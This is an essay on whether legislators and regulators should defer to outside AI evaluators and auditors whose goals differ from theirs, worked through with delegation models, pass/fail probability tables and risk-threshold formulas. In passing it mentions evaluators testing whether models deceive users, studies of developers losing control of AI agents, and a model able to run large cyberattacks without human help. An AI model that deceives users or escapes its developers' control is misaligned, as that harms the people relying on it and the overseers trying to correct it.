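# Trusting Independent Groups with Different Goals to Guide AI Safety Regulation

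## Who the independent groups are and how their goals can differ

In AI regulation, independent groups are evaluators, auditors and advisory panels that neither build the AI system in question nor belong to the organisation relying on their judgement. The relying organisation may be a legislature, a regulator, an AI company or a campaign group. Often it cannot work out alone how dangerous a system is or what a rule should require. It defers to an outside group when it lets that group's judgement settle the matter or count heavily in it. Investors do this with financial auditors, and airline passengers do it with engineers they will never meet. In AI the practice is new and mostly voluntary. It is also awkward, because the people who know most about the risks often want something different from the people who have to write the rules.

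### Why governments and companies ask outsiders

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the information about them, including how they trained a model, which safeguards are running, and what went wrong in internal tests. They have good reason to keep some of this secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, since publishing them could help people who want to make one. Many of the remaining details need an expert to interpret them. So more openness helps, but it does not replace giving an outside expert access.

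Officials have much less information, staff and computing power than the AI industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes briefings to American policymakers as infrequent and, when they happen, "high-level and sanitized". Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help. Weeks after its release, the federal agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Hatheway (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Regulators can try to hire some of these graduates, but they pay less, and the models keep changing.

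Companies have the information and the staff, but outsiders have little reason to take their word. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said, "Companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." This is a problem even if nobody lies, because a company that judges whether its own product is ready loses money every week it waits, and its safety staff know that. Brundage and colleagues point to Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had come to certify 96% of the plane's parts itself, and in internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported "undue pressure" from management.

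An AI company might test its models honestly and still be unable to prove it to a sceptical legislator or an insurer, so companies have their own reason to bring in outsiders.

### The main kinds of group

The best-known evaluators are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, to find out whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. It publishes measurements, investigates incidents, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research and SecureBio are more specialized. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive their users, and SecureBio for its work on biological risks. Most outside evaluators have only the access of an ordinary paying user, but a few have had early access to unreleased models, and embedded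 evaluators work inside the company almost as employees would.

Governments have built evaluators too. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. They add that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so all of this work depends on companies' goodwill.

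Its American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Its allocation of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. IFP puts the figure at $15 million because it also counts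 a loan, and estimates that the centre would need $84 million to do everything the administration's plan requires of it.

These institutes are independent of only some of the organisations that rely on them. The AI Security Institute is part of the British science department, so the department is relying on its own staff when it uses the institute's work to write AI policy. For an American state or a French hospital, the institute is an outside group.

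Commercial firms are a third kind of independent group. Booz Allen, the defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), and Irregular specialises in security testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Kahn (2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*) that accounting and product-testing firms could follow. Demand is about to grow, since six large companies have voluntarily pledged to the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The supply of auditors may not keep up, since Kahn notes that few people have both technical and governance skills, and that the companies needing audits often hire them away. Despite its name,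 Brundage's own organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes audits and works on standards for them but has no plans to conduct any.

Scientific advisory panels bring experts together to review existing evidence and draw conclusions from it. They usually don't run their own tests. President Trump has commissioned such a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Because the council is so close to the White House, a state legislature could treat its report as outside advice more easily than the president could.

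### Five things a group may be asked to do

At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led work with outside testers at OpenAI, complained that nobody had a clear framework for which evaluators to trust, and in what areas. A group that deserves trust on one task may deserve much less on another, so it helps to consider the tasks in the following hypothetical case.

A state legislature has passed a law requiring frontier developers to safety-test each new model before release. The test measures how well a model can help someone break into a hospital's computer network. A state agency must decide how strict the test should be by setting how many hours the testers get, which of the model's safeguards stay on, and what success rate counts as a fail. The agency has a small staff, none of whom has built a large model. The best-informed evaluator it could turn to has tested earlier models from several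 developers and knows how such tests go wrong. That evaluator has also argued publicly for years that companies release models too quickly. The agency has broader concerns because it must protect hospitals but also let them have useful software, and the governor would prefer that employers stay in the state.

The agency could ask the evaluator only to report facts, such as how many times in 200 attempts the model got into the network. Brundage and colleagues call this "evaluation", by which they mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Most of METR's published work is evaluation in this sense, as are the American centre's tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

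It could ask the evaluator to **check compliance**, which means finding out whether the developer ran the test that the rule requires and reported the result accurately. The same authors use "verification" to mean confirming one specific claim. An audit is broader. It systematically examines a company's records, technology and conduct to see whether its claims are accurate and whether it meets the relevant standards, which someone must already have written.

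A regulator could also ask for advice, such as whether testers should get forty hours or four hundred. METR gives the European AI Office technical assistance of this kind, and the AI Security Institute openly aims to shape policymaking around the world.

The agency could go further and let the evaluator **write the standard**, drafting the test that every developer must pass. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, writes standards that it would like auditors to check AI companies against. METR has done something similar without an official mandate. It prototyped a scheme under which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models' measured abilities grow, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea.

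Last, the agency could give the evaluator power to **permit or block**, so that no model goes on sale in the state without the evaluator's approval. American law has required such approval for new medicines since the aftermath of a 1937 drug disaster that killed more than 100 people, and aviation regulators approve aircraft designs before anyone flies in them. None of the evaluators described above has any similar power. Hatheway pointed out that even the federal review of new models that the White House was considering in May 2026 would not necessarily have stopped a release.

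An evaluator's own goals can affect some of these tasks more than others. They can strongly influence a decision to sign off but have little effect on a count of break-ins, though someone still had to choose what to count. Groups also drift from one task into another without anyone deciding that they should. An evaluator that drafts a test and later checks whether companies pass it is partly judging its own work.

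### Goals, beliefs and interests

Suppose the evaluator now tells the agency to make the test much stricter, but the agency would have preferred a milder one. They could disagree for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

The agency and the evaluator may have **different goals**, meaning that they want different outcomes or weigh the same outcomes differently. Suppose both estimate a 1% chance that a new model leads to a serious attack on a hospital within a year. Each has a risk threshold, the probability of harm above which it thinks a restriction is justified. The agency's threshold is 2% and the evaluator's is 0.5%, so they disagree about the rule even though they agree on every fact, and more testing would not resolve the disagreement.

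They may instead have **different beliefs about the facts**. Both would restrict a model if the chance of an attack reached 2%, but the evaluator puts the chance at 4% and the agency's staff put it at 1%. More evidence could in principle close this gap. Many disagreements about AI regulation are partly of this kind. Brundage and colleagues observe that people who expect faster progress in AI should also want outside scrutiny to improve faster. Two officials with the same concern for safety and for cheap software can therefore disagree sharply about regulation because one expects much stronger models next year.

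The evaluator may instead have a **conflict of interest**, a financial, career or personal stake that gives it a reason to misreport its findings. Perhaps it agrees with the agency on both numbers but reports 4% because it sells testing by the hour and the stricter test would triple its income. People usually worry about the opposite, that a conflict of interest will make an evaluator too lenient. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from it for audit work and $27 million for consulting, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep the client happy. AI evaluators often depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its models, and sometimes for money.

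With these made-up figures, the three cases look like this:

| | Honest estimate of the risk | Risk threshold | Estimate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Evaluator with different goals | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Evaluator with different beliefs | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Evaluator with a conflict of interest | 1% | 2% | 4% |

All three evaluators recommend the stricter test. The one with different goals is the easiest to use, because it honestly reports 1%, which the agency can compare with its own threshold. The other two both report 4%, so the agency can't tell from the figure alone which one it is dealing with. It would have to look at the evidence behind the estimate and at who gains from it.

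Public argument tends to conflate goals, beliefs and interests. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties both to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members consider AI catastrophe a top concern. The complaint about effective altruism is mainly about goals, perhaps also about beliefs, and implies that they would be too cautious, while the complaint about company ties is about interests and implies that they would not be cautious enough. METR's reply that it takes no funding from frontier developers is relevant only to the complaint about company ties.

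The American centre's tasks, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A European regulator reading the centre's test results is therefore dealing with a body that openly has different goals. That alone is no reason to think the results are wrong. But according to the Associated Press story, staff now report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that somebody could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry. If that happened, the results would be unreliable for everyone.

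Real groups are less clear-cut than those in the table. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely are probably the most drawn to working for an evaluator, so unusual beliefs and unusual goals tend to occur together. Someone who hopes for a job at a frontier developer may come to sincerely believe that its models are safe. The state agency's evaluator is a simpler case. It has nothing to gain from a stricter test and it reports what it finds, but it would give up more useful software than the agency would for the same reduction in risk.

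## Deciding whether different goals rule out deference

The state agency could decide for itself how strict the hospital test will be, or it could defer to its evaluator, which is honest but has different goals. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in companies and legislatures. They usually conclude that a moderate difference in goals does less damage than the decision-maker's own lack of knowledge.

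### A model of the choice

Suppose the agency only has to decide how many hours, from 0 to 400, testers get to try to break into the hospital's network. The right number for the agency is the one it would choose if it knew everything the evaluator knows. The evaluator knows that number, but the agency thinks every number in the range is equally likely. The evaluator always wants more hours than the right number, by a fixed amount that both of them know.

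To simplify the algebra, let 400 hours equal 1. The right strictness, θ, is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agency wants the actual strictness, y, to equal θ, and the evaluator wants it to equal θ + b. If b is 0.1, the evaluator wants 40 hours more than the agency does. The agency's loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Economists call this difference in goals, b, the evaluator's "bias", but the term doesn't imply dishonesty. Bengt Holmström studied delegation this way in 1977, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) did the same for advice.

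If the agency **decides alone**, its best guess is the middle of the range, 200 hours, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

It could **delegate fully** and accept whatever the evaluator chooses. The evaluator chooses θ + b every time, so the agency always loses b².

The agency could **ask for advice** that it can't check, and then decide, but the evaluator would have a reason to exaggerate. If the agency took each recommendation at face value, an evaluator with b = 0.1 would add 40 hours. If the agency subtracted 40 to correct for this, the evaluator would add 80. As each side keeps adjusting to the other, exact numbers stop being informative. Crawford and Sobel proved that the evaluator can credibly send only a coarse message, which in effect reports which of several intervals θ lies in.

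With b = 0.1, the most informative advice the evaluator can credibly give is whether the right number is below or above 120 hours. The agency responds with the midpoint of the interval it hears, so it sets either 60 hours or 260. The evaluator has no reason to lie, because it prefers 60 when the right number is below 120 and 260 when it is above. If the right number is exactly 120, the evaluator would like 160, which is equally far from 60 and 260.

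The evaluator must be indifferent in the same way at every boundary between intervals. Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011) note in *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* that this makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. The lengths must add up to 1, so with N intervals the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which must be positive. An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through b = 0.1 in *Noisy talk* and get 37/1200, or about 0.031. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval is possible and the advice is worthless.

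Finally, the agency could **delegate with a ceiling**, letting the evaluator choose any strictness up to 1 − b, which is 360 hours when b = 0.1. When θ is below 1 − 2b, the evaluator gets the strictness it wants and the agency loses b². When θ is higher, the evaluator chooses the ceiling, which is anywhere from b too strict to b too lenient. These cases add 2b³/3 to the expected loss, for a total of b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

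The agency's expected losses are:

| | b = 0.1 (40 hours) | b = 0.2 (80 hours) | b = 0.3 (120 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegate fully | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Ask for advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Delegate with a ceiling | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

When the evaluator wants 40 hours too many, full delegation cuts the agency's expected loss by almost 90% compared with deciding alone. The two options break even at a gap of about 115 hours, so at 120 full delegation is slightly worse. Delegating with a ceiling is still clearly better than deciding alone at 120, and it keeps an advantage until the gap reaches 200 hours (b = 0.5). Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that no other binding rule does better than this ceiling, even one that involves randomness. If the gap is larger than 200 hours,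 the agency should ignore the evaluator and pick 200 hours.

Full delegation beats advice whenever the advice would contain any information at all, even though most officials would feel safer keeping the final decision. An evaluator that can only advise has to consider how the agency will react, and most of what it knows never reaches the agency, whereas an evaluator that makes the decision can use what it knows directly. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict between the two parties' goals isn't too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

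Delegation works only if the agency keeps its word. When the evaluator picks 240 hours, the agency can work out that 200 is right and will be tempted to cut the number. An evaluator that expects the cut will ask for more, and its choice becomes advice again. Better ways of communicating help much less than a binding promise. Blume and colleagues showed that a small chance of garbling the evaluator's messages can make its advice more informative, because the evaluator has less to gain from exaggerating. But Goltsman and colleagues showed that even the best neutral go-between can't get the expected loss below b(1 − b)/3. With b = 0.1 that is 0.030, compared with 0.031 for ordinary advice and 0.009 for delegation with a ceiling.

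### Choosing the group closest to you

If several groups are available, the natural choice is the one whose goals are most like your own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. It follows from the model because every loss in the table either rises with b or stays the same. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports that earlier theorists found the principle to hold when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their goals. It can fail when some candidates are more capable than others or when they lack relevant information.

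Competence is the most common reason it fails. Suppose one group shares the agency's goals exactly but can remove only half of the agency's uncertainty. Delegating to that group leaves an expected loss of 1/24, or 0.042. Delegating to a fully informed group that wants 80 hours more than the agency does leaves a loss of 0.040, so the agency does slightly better with the group that disagrees. In general, delegating to a group that removes only part of the uncertainty leaves an expected loss of b² plus the remaining uncertainty. Full delegation therefore beats deciding alone only if the group removes more than a fraction 12b² of the uncertainty, which is 12% for a gap of 40 hours and 48% for a gap of 80.

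Jo's own objection is that an organisation doesn't have a single set of goals. In her model a subordinate drafts a decision and a boss can change it, but changing it takes time and effort. Suppose the evaluator's staff want 80 hours more than the agency does, and the director will overrule a draft only if it is more than 30 hours from the director's own choice. If the director agrees exactly with the agency, the staff will ask for 30 hours too many and get them. If the director wants 30 hours fewer than the agency does, the most the staff can get is the number the agency wants. So an agency that looks only at who runs an evaluator could choose the wrong one.

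Real legislatures don't follow the ally principle consistently either. Researchers have no good measure of what government agencies want, so they usually check whether legislators delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Jo reports that Epstein and O'Halloran found this pattern in important acts of Congress after the Second World War, but Volden did not find it in state welfare policy between 1935 and 1996. This is weak evidence about whether the principle is good advice, because legislators may delegate for bad reasons.

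So far we have assumed that the evaluator already knows the answer. In practice it often has to do a lot of work to find out, and the agency can't easily see how hard it tried. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that giving someone more real authority encourages initiative but means giving up some control. An evaluator that expects an official to ignore its work has little reason to spend months on it.

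Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, found that a small difference in goals can be useful when the evaluator chooses how much effort to put into research. In their model, if the research fails, the evaluator falls back on its best uninformed guess. The agency can make the evaluator work harder by forbidding choices close to that guess, which makes failure less attractive. If the two have identical goals, they share the same guess, so forbidding it hurts them both. If the evaluator wants slightly more testing than the agency does, the agency can forbid the evaluator's guess, say 215 hours, and still allow its own, 200 hours.

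The useful gap is small. With the research cost in Ball and Gao's main example, the ideal b is at most about 0.045, or 18 hours on the agency's scale. So their result doesn't justify looking for an evaluator with very different goals. It does suggest that an agency shouldn't spend much money or give up much expertise to replace an evaluator that differs slightly with one that agrees perfectly.

Differences in belief can have a similar effect. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) consider a choice between two policies, which could here be a mild test and a strict one. Suppose the agency is 90% sure that the mild test is right. An expert who agrees expects that investigating would raise the chance of a correct decision by at most 10 percentage points, and may not bother. An expert who thinks the odds are even expects a gain of up to 50 points. In their fuller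 model, the best expert leans the same way as the person delegating but is less certain, and they show that a suitable difference in preferences can achieve the same result.

The ranking of delegation and advice can also reverse when the expert has to pay for each piece of evidence. In preliminary calculations, Argenziano and colleagues found that asking for advice is then best if the goals are close, deciding alone is best if they are far apart, and delegation is best only in a narrow range in between. A decision-maker who keeps the final say can threaten to ignore badly researched advice, which can make the expert do more research than the decision-maker would do herself. The hospital evaluator has already tested models from several developers, so the original ranking probably applies to it. For a kind of system that nobody has tested yet, the agency may do better to keep the decision and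 insist on seeing thorough research.

### Advice from a group with a known leaning

Often the agency can't or won't hand over the decision and wants only a pass or a fail from the evaluator. Randall Calvert, a political scientist, argued in 1985 that a rational decision-maker may learn more from an adviser with a known leaning than from a neutral one. For example, a pass is informative when it comes from an evaluator known to be hard to satisfy.

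Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous to hospitals. A cautious group passes 40% of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones. A neutral group passes 90% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe and 100 dangerous, they would give these results:

| | Safe models | Dangerous models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group passes | 360 | 5 | 1.4% |
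| Neutral group passes | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Cautious group fails | 540 | 95 | 15% |
| Neutral group fails | 90 | 80 | 47% |

The cautious group's pass is more reassuring, but its fail is much less alarming, because it fails most of the safe models too.

Which group is more useful depends on what the agency would do without either of them. Suppose the agency restricts any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. If each of the 1,000 models starts with a 10% chance, the agency would restrict them all. A pass from the neutral group wouldn't change that decision, because it only lowers the chance to 2.4%. A pass from the cautious group lowers it to 2% or less, so the agency would allow the 365 models that group passes.

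If only 1% of models are dangerous, the agency would normally allow them all. A fail from the cautious group raises the chance that a model is dangerous to only 1.6%, which isn't enough to make the agency act. A fail from the neutral group raises it to 7.5%, and the agency would restrict the model. A regulator inclined to permit models should therefore want to hear from a group that rarely fails them, while one already inclined to restrict them should want a group that rarely passes them.

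The agency's tolerance for risk also matters. If it accepted a risk of up to 5% in the earlier case where 10% of models are dangerous, it would now allow a model after a pass from either group, and it should prefer the neutral one. For every 1,000 models, the neutral group lets through 15 more dangerous ones but also 450 more safe ones, which is a good trade for an agency with a 5% threshold.

The cautious group's pass is informative because a safe model is eight times as likely to receive one as a dangerous model, compared with four and a half times for the neutral group. Caution alone wouldn't make it informative. A group that passed 5% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones would be extremely strict, but the agency would learn nothing from its verdicts. The agency also needs a rough idea of how often each group passes safe and dangerous models, which it can get only from a record of past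 verdicts.

If people at METR are too worried about AI catastrophe, as some complain, a legislator should take METR's warnings less seriously than she otherwise would, but find its reassurances more convincing. She would have good reason to ignore METR altogether only if that worry led METR to report the same findings for every model.

### Keeping a promise that the agency would break

In the arguments so far, a difference in goals is mostly a drawback that the agency accepts in return for knowledge, but sometimes the difference is the reason to delegate.

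Suppose a developer has a model that would fail the hospital test, and could fix it for $10 million. If it doesn't, allowing the model would cause attacks with an expected cost of $20 million, and blocking it would cost the state $30 million in lost jobs and useful software. The agency has promised to block any model that fails, but it will make an exception because allowing this one costs the state less. The developer expects this, so it doesn't fix the model, and the state bears the expected $20 million cost.

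If the agency instead gives the power to block to an evaluator that cares twice as much about attacks, the evaluator will treat them as a $40 million cost and block the model. A developer that expects this will fix the model if selling it is worth more than $10 million. The fixed model then goes on sale and the state loses nothing. This result is better by the agency's own standards, and it depends on the evaluator having different ones, because an evaluator that shared the agency's goals would have made the same exception.

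Economists know this argument best from central banking. Governments promise low inflation and are then tempted to allow more of it for a short-lived boom. Workers and businesses expect this and raise wages and prices in advance. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) credits Kenneth Rogoff with pointing out in 1985 that society can be better off with an independent central banker who is averse to inflation and whom politicians can't overrule afterwards. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes delegating to make promises believable from the more familiar practice of delegating to save effort and use expertise. A legislature that wants to save effort should choose a delegate who shares its goals, but it needs one who can resist it if it wants people to believe its promises.

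Under this commitment, the stricter evaluator will block the model even if nobody knows how to fix it, and the state will then lose $30 million instead of $20 million. The arrangement makes sense when developers can respond to the threat, as they often can by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The more often they can't, the more money the state loses through decisions the agency disagrees with.

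Alesina and Tabellini also argue that, in general, decisions suit independent officials when the work depends on technical ability, when politicians would be tempted to go back on their promises, and when powerful interest groups have a lot at stake. They favour politicians when the public's wishes are uncertain or changing, and when a good policy has to compensate the people who lose from it. By these criteria, the case for delegation is strong for deciding how to test a model, which takes rare skills and in which a few rich companies have a lot at stake, but much weaker for deciding how many jobs to risk for safer hospitals.

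They warn that politicians delegate for different reasons. Elected officials like to hand over risky tasks so that someone else takes the blame for failures, and to keep the tasks that bring in campaign contributions. So a legislature's eagerness to defer to an evaluator doesn't show that deferring is wise.

### When the argument for deference fails

The model assumes that the agency knows how far the evaluator's goals are from its own (b). The agency usually has to guess, and this uncertainty increases its expected loss. If b is known to be 0.2, the expected loss from full delegation is 0.040. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its average is still 0.2, but because large errors are disproportionately bad, the expected loss doubles to 0.080, which is barely lower than the loss from deciding alone.

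A ceiling helps here too. Suppose the agency believes that b is 0.1 and sets the ceiling at 360 hours, but b is really 0.3. Its expected loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right ceiling and 0.083 if it decided alone. If b is really 0.4, the loss rises to 0.102, and the agency would have done better deciding alone. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong, 1995) describes how limits stop an untrustworthy delegate from doing things the principal dislikes, but also restrict a delegate who would have used the freedom well.

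Uncertainty about a group's goals is also a reason to defer to it only on particular questions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes delegation to AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any expert. It proves that someone who would delegate every possible decision to an expert must, on learning what the expert believes and wants, come to agree with all of its preferences. Hardly any evaluator could meet that standard. But delegating one kind of decision can be reasonable even when the two sides' values differ considerably. The agency might trust the evaluator to set testing hours for hospital attacks but not to decide whether the state should allow open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

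The evaluator must also know more than the agency about the decision, which isn't guaranteed. The right number of hours depends partly on how such tests go wrong, which the evaluator knows well, and partly on how much hospitals need the software, which the agency may know better. If the agency's staff could already get close to the right answer, the evaluator's expertise would add less, and even a small difference in goals could outweigh it. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that many results about delegation assume a decision-maker is equally uncertain about the effects of every policy. That is doubtful here, because the agency probably understands its current testing rules better than any new ones.

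More expertise isn't always better. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that when the difference in goals is intermediate, there is always a less expert delegate who would serve the principal better than a perfectly informed one. This delegate can't tell certain situations apart, and so can't take advantage of the differences between them. The result is hard to use in practice, because the agency would need a delegate who is ignorant of exactly the right things. When the difference in goals is small, the better-informed group is the better choice.

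The most important assumption is that what the evaluator wants depends on the facts. An evaluator with different goals always asks for 40 hours too many, so its request still rises and falls with the right number. An evaluator that sells testing by the hour and cares only about its income would ask for 400 hours every time. If the agency delegated fully to that evaluator, its expected loss would be 0.333, four times as much as if it decided alone. A ceiling of 360 hours would reduce the loss only to 0.243, because the evaluator would always choose 360. The best ceiling for such an evaluator is 200 hours, the same number the agency would have chosen without it.

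## Separating findings from judgements of acceptable risk

An honest, well-informed evaluator can still lead the agency to the wrong decision if it reports only a verdict. The verdict "this model is acceptable" combines a finding, such as a 1% chance of a serious attack, with a view about how much risk to tolerate. The agency needs the finding but has its own view about tolerable risk. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can report findings without also judging how much risk is acceptable.

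### Why an honest verdict contains values

Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so anyone who accepts a claim has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A scientist who accepts either claim has therefore made an ethical judgement, perhaps without noticing. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim **inductive risk**.

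Suppose the agency passes a model only if testers can show that it gets into the hospital's network in less than 2% of attempts. The evaluator runs 200 attempts, and the model never gets in. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result rules out success rates above 1.5%, so the model passes. At 99% confidence, the same data rule out only rates above 2.3%, so the model fails. Choosing 95% means passing more of the dangerous models but failing fewer of the safe ones, and the evaluator can't use statistics to decide whether that is a good trade.

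Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Many people use the same hypothesis for different purposes, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. A 1% chance that a model will leak the records it handles may be tolerable for a school's timetables but not for a hospital's patient files.

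Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that someone can be 1% confident of something without accepting any further claim about it. That seems right for private beliefs, but an adviser has to communicate hers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but still concludes that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of how they must report their results. If the agency's form has boxes for "low", "medium" and "high" risk, and the evaluator's view falls on the line between two of them, the evaluator has to choose which way to err.

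In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas made the most damaging objection to Jeffrey. She pointed out that scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report. One of her examples was a set of slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides on three occasions over about twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist has more reason to count those as showing tumours if they worry more about missing a cause of cancer than about needless regulation.

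The hospital test has borderline cases too. Suppose the model never reaches patient records but gets into the appointment system in five of its 200 attempts. The evaluator can honestly report a success rate of either 0% or 2.5%, depending on whether getting into the appointment system counts as a success.

Findings are still more than opinions. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but must never take the place of evidence. An evaluator that fears attacks on hospitals may count the appointment system as a break-in if it explains that it has done so, but it may not report a break-in that didn't happen. The agency can also undo the evaluator's choice about borderline cases by asking for the count with and without them, which it can't do if the evaluator reports only that the risk is "unacceptable".

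### Working out a risk threshold

Once it has a probability, the agency has to compare it with its own risk threshold. The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the agency restricts a model that was in fact safe, the state bears a cost c in lost software and jobs. If it allows a model that was dangerous, the state bears a loss L. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Allowing the model then has an expected cost of pL, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Restricting is better when

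pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(c + L).

The threshold is therefore c/(c + L), and only the ratio of the two costs matters.

Suppose the evaluator reports a 4% chance that a new model is dangerous, and both a patients' group and the state's economic development office accept this estimate. The patients' group thinks allowing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one, while the development office thinks it would be nine times as bad.

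| | Threshold | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of restricting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' group (L = 99c) | 1% | 3.96c | 0.96c | Restrict |
| Development office (L = 9c) | 10% | 0.36c | 0.96c | Allow |

They reach opposite verdicts from the same finding, and neither has misread the evidence. If the evaluator had said only that the risk was "unacceptable", the development office might have accepted that judgement and restricted a model it had good reason to allow.

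The formula can also convert a threshold into a ratio of harms, which is useful because few officials can say offhand what probability of disaster they would tolerate. The agency's 2% threshold in the earlier example implies that it thinks a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a needless restriction. The evaluator's 0.5% threshold implies a ratio of 199. A legislator could ask herself whether she would restrict 49 safe models to stop one dangerous one. If she finds that excessive, her threshold is higher than 2%.

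These calculations assume that the state loses nothing overall when it restricts a dangerous model. If it instead loses c whenever it restricts a model, dangerous or not, the threshold becomes c/L. This barely changes the results, which become 1.01% for the patients' group and 11.1% for the development office.

The kind of restriction matters much more. Say an attack would cost $500 million, a ban $30 million and a month's delay $1 million. The threshold for a ban is then 5.7%, but the threshold for a delay is only 0.2%, if a month is long enough for the developer to fix the problem. At 4%, the agency should delay the model but not ban it. An agency that asks only whether the risk is acceptable would miss this option.

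### Asking for the parts of a verdict

Before reading an evaluator's overall conclusion, the agency should ask what probability of harm the evaluator estimates, what range it considers reasonable, what evidence supports both, and what threshold it used to reach its verdict. The agency can then apply its own threshold to the estimate.

The range around the evaluator's estimate helps the agency decide whether to pay for more testing. Suppose the estimate is 4%, with a range of 1.5% to 7%. The patients' group would restrict the model at any value in that range and the development office would allow it, so more testing would waste money for both of them. The agency's threshold of 2% is below the estimate but inside the range, so the agency should restrict the model for now, though further tests could change its decision.

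Knowing the evaluator's threshold is useful when the evaluator can't or won't give a probability. An agency with a threshold of 2% can accept a pass from an evaluator with a threshold of 0.5%, but it can't tell from a fail whether the risk is above 2%.

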